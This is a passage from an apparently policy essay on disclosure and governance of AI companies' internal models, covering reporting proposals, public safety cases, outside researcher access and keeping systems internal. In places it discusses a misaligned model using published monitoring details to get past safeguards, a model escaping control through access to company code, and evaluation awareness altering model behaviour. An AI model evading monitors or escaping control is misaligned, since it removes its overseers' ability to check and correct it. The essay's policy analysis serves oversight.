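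| Safety measures | Monitoring, attempts to defeat it, tests for misalignment | Helps attackers, or the model itself, get past safeguards | Publish training principles, share details of safeguards securely |
| Governance | Who has access, banned uses, how staff report problems | Embarrasses the company and may discourage it from looking for faults | Publish the rules, allow confidential reviews |

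They usefully distinguish safety measures that a company can disclose safely from those whose disclosure would help an attacker. A company can explain how it trains a model to behave without helping anyone defeat that training, but a map of which computers the monitoring software covers would greatly help a thief, or a misaligned model that read it.

The remedies work less well when a company wants to avoid embarrassment. A confidential report protects it from bad headlines, but a regulator may still find its practices inadequate. Charnock and colleagues accept this but argue that the company is better off learning about a weakness early. That is probably true of an honest company with a fixable problem, but a company that expects a regulator to stop its most valuable project may disagree.

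They suggest starting with four questions, which they think would tell outsiders a lot at little cost:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do its internal models differ in ability from its public ones?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to its training code does a human expert review, and how?

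The question about the gap between internal and public models matters most for a first advanced system. Companies can publish similar information, as Anthropic did when it disclosed that its staff reported an average fourfold productivity gain with Mythos Preview.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report whenever their use of internal models changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. The fixed interval suits ordinary progress. But in the last months of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week, so about 13 years' worth could go unreported in 90 days. At that speed, timely reporting would depend on the company admitting that a change was significant. Charnock and colleagues also discuss requiring a new report whenever a change invalidates the last safety case, which would give outsiders something to check the company's decision against.

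None of this helps if the report is false. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because others can later use a written record against them. But a company with a decisive lead might have little reason to fear that. This is the best reason to pair published reports with outside testers who can examine the systems.

### Scores, a public safety case and ten thousand researchers

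Kokotajlo's proposals for the AI Futures Project go further. He wants chief executives to say publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. Such a promise is easy to make and nobody can verify it, but employees could hold their leaders to it. His other proposals would help people tell whether a company had broken it.

A company would keep a public list of its best internal results once its models reach an agreed score on certain tests. Because the trigger is a number, this avoids the argument over what counts as AGI. It also adds little work, since companies run such tests anyway. The list would have the same weaknesses as all test scores. It would also show rivals exactly how far behind they were, and in Armstrong's model that information is dangerous in a close race. Publishing the results in broad bands, a month or two late, would reduce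 that problem and still give the public most of the information it needs.

He also wants each company to publish a safety case, keep it up to date and accept public comments. Employees could criticise it online without the company's approval. This seems to be his best idea, because arguments about why a system is safe do little to help a competitor build one, and a small group is most likely to fool itself about those arguments. The company would have to remove some details of its safeguards, and outsiders couldn't check the evidence for every claim, but they could still notice a missing threat or a bad inference. For example, cheema noticed that Anthropic had failed to estimate how evaluation awareness affected its model's behaviour.

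The most ambitious proposal is to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model the company still uses internally. They could then study misalignment in the newest systems instead of last year's. If each ran 100 tasks without seeing a particular failure, the million tasks would suggest a failure rate below about 0.0003%, compared with 0.06% if fifty employees did the same. Kokotajlo expects his measures to bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem, although the researchers would duplicate much of one another's work.

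Giving about 10,000 researchers access would certainly lead to some incidents. If each had a 0.1% chance per month of misusing the model or losing a password, there would be about ten incidents a month. That rate is tolerable if the model's main danger is that it speeds up AI research, since a stolen account gives a thief only a little computing time. It is much harder to accept if the model can break into well-defended networks. Anthropic had given only about 200 organisations access to Mythos Preview by June 2026. A company could start with a few hundred researchers, withhold versions that never refuse a request, and admit more researchers as its monitoring is shown to work.

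Kokotajlo admits that his measures would let bad actors learn some things sooner. He thinks companies and officials will exaggerate this drawback, since in his view China's leaders will probably already know most of this information. He is less sure of these particular policies than of his general case against secrecy.

### Anthropic's promise

On 7 May 2026, Anthropic promised to give the public "more detailed information" about how AI tools had sped up its own work, and to share ideas about what self-improving AI might lead to. It made the promise in an agenda published by the Anthropic Institute, its in-house group that studies AI's effects on society. The agenda includes AI systems' role in building better AI systems.

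Anthropic's promise specifies no threshold, deadline or measurement, so the company could keep it without revealing how capable its best private system is. This makes it weaker than Axios' *Behind the Curtain* suggested when it described the promise as one "to tell the public when the machine starts building itself". Axios also noted that the agenda helps the company's image as the responsible developer.

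Still, the institute's agenda includes more than publicity. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who runs it, told Axios he saw a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. The institute also wants to work out how to hold a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, which would test how company leaders, boards and governments make decisions and could reveal that nobody has decided whom to contact.

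Anthropic followed up within a month with *When AI builds itself*, which used previously unpublished internal data to show that AI was already accelerating the company's work. It added that AI could not yet design and build its own successor without people. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that OpenAI had publicly warned in December 2025 that self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it.

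Both companies have therefore accepted that the public should hear about this. A promise to disclose it when a specific event occurs would be much more useful. For example, Anthropic could commit to telling the public within two weeks if AI systems have chosen and run most of its experiments for a month.

### Keeping the strongest models inside for good

A company might decide never to release its best systems. In late 2026, people inside and outside Anthropic and OpenAI were debating this option. Safe Superintelligence already plans something close to it. The company aims to have a single product, and Stix and colleagues infer from this that it would keep every earlier system to itself, including any that others would call AGI.

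Private testing has advantages. Criminals can't open an account, and competitors can't train their own models on the system's answers. The company can also switch the system off without cutting off hospitals or banks that depend on it.

Whether these advantages are enough depends on why the system is too dangerous to release. If customers might use it to make a weapon, keeping it inside the company removes most of the potential misusers. But if the danger is that the system might escape control, keeping it inside and giving it research work with access to the company's code may be the riskiest thing to do with it. The cautious choice in that case is to stop using it, or to use it only in small, closely watched experiments.

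An internal-only policy also concentrates power further. The company would have a model better than any person or other AI at research, strategy and hacking, while everyone else was still using last year's model. The public would also lose the benefits, including the security fixes that Project Glasswing's partners got from Mythos Preview.

Withholding a system permanently may not protect people for long from the misuse it could enable, because that protection ends when a rival releases a similar system. The policy makes most sense as a way to gain months for a specific purpose, such as improving the screening of DNA orders.

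If a company does keep a system internal, Stix and colleagues recommend that it write a system card before its staff start using the system, and share the card with selected employees and government agencies. The company would also limit who can use the system and for what, and set up a board to oversee those decisions. They also suggest that the government help with security and energy supplies in return for information about internal systems. That would give a company a reason to share information even when it has no product to release.

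The oversight board should include people the chief executive can't dismiss, since the executive may be the one misusing the system. The public should at least learn that the system exists, what kinds of work it does, why the company is withholding it, and who outside the company has tested it. That would give lawmakers and journalists enough to start asking questions without helping a thief much.
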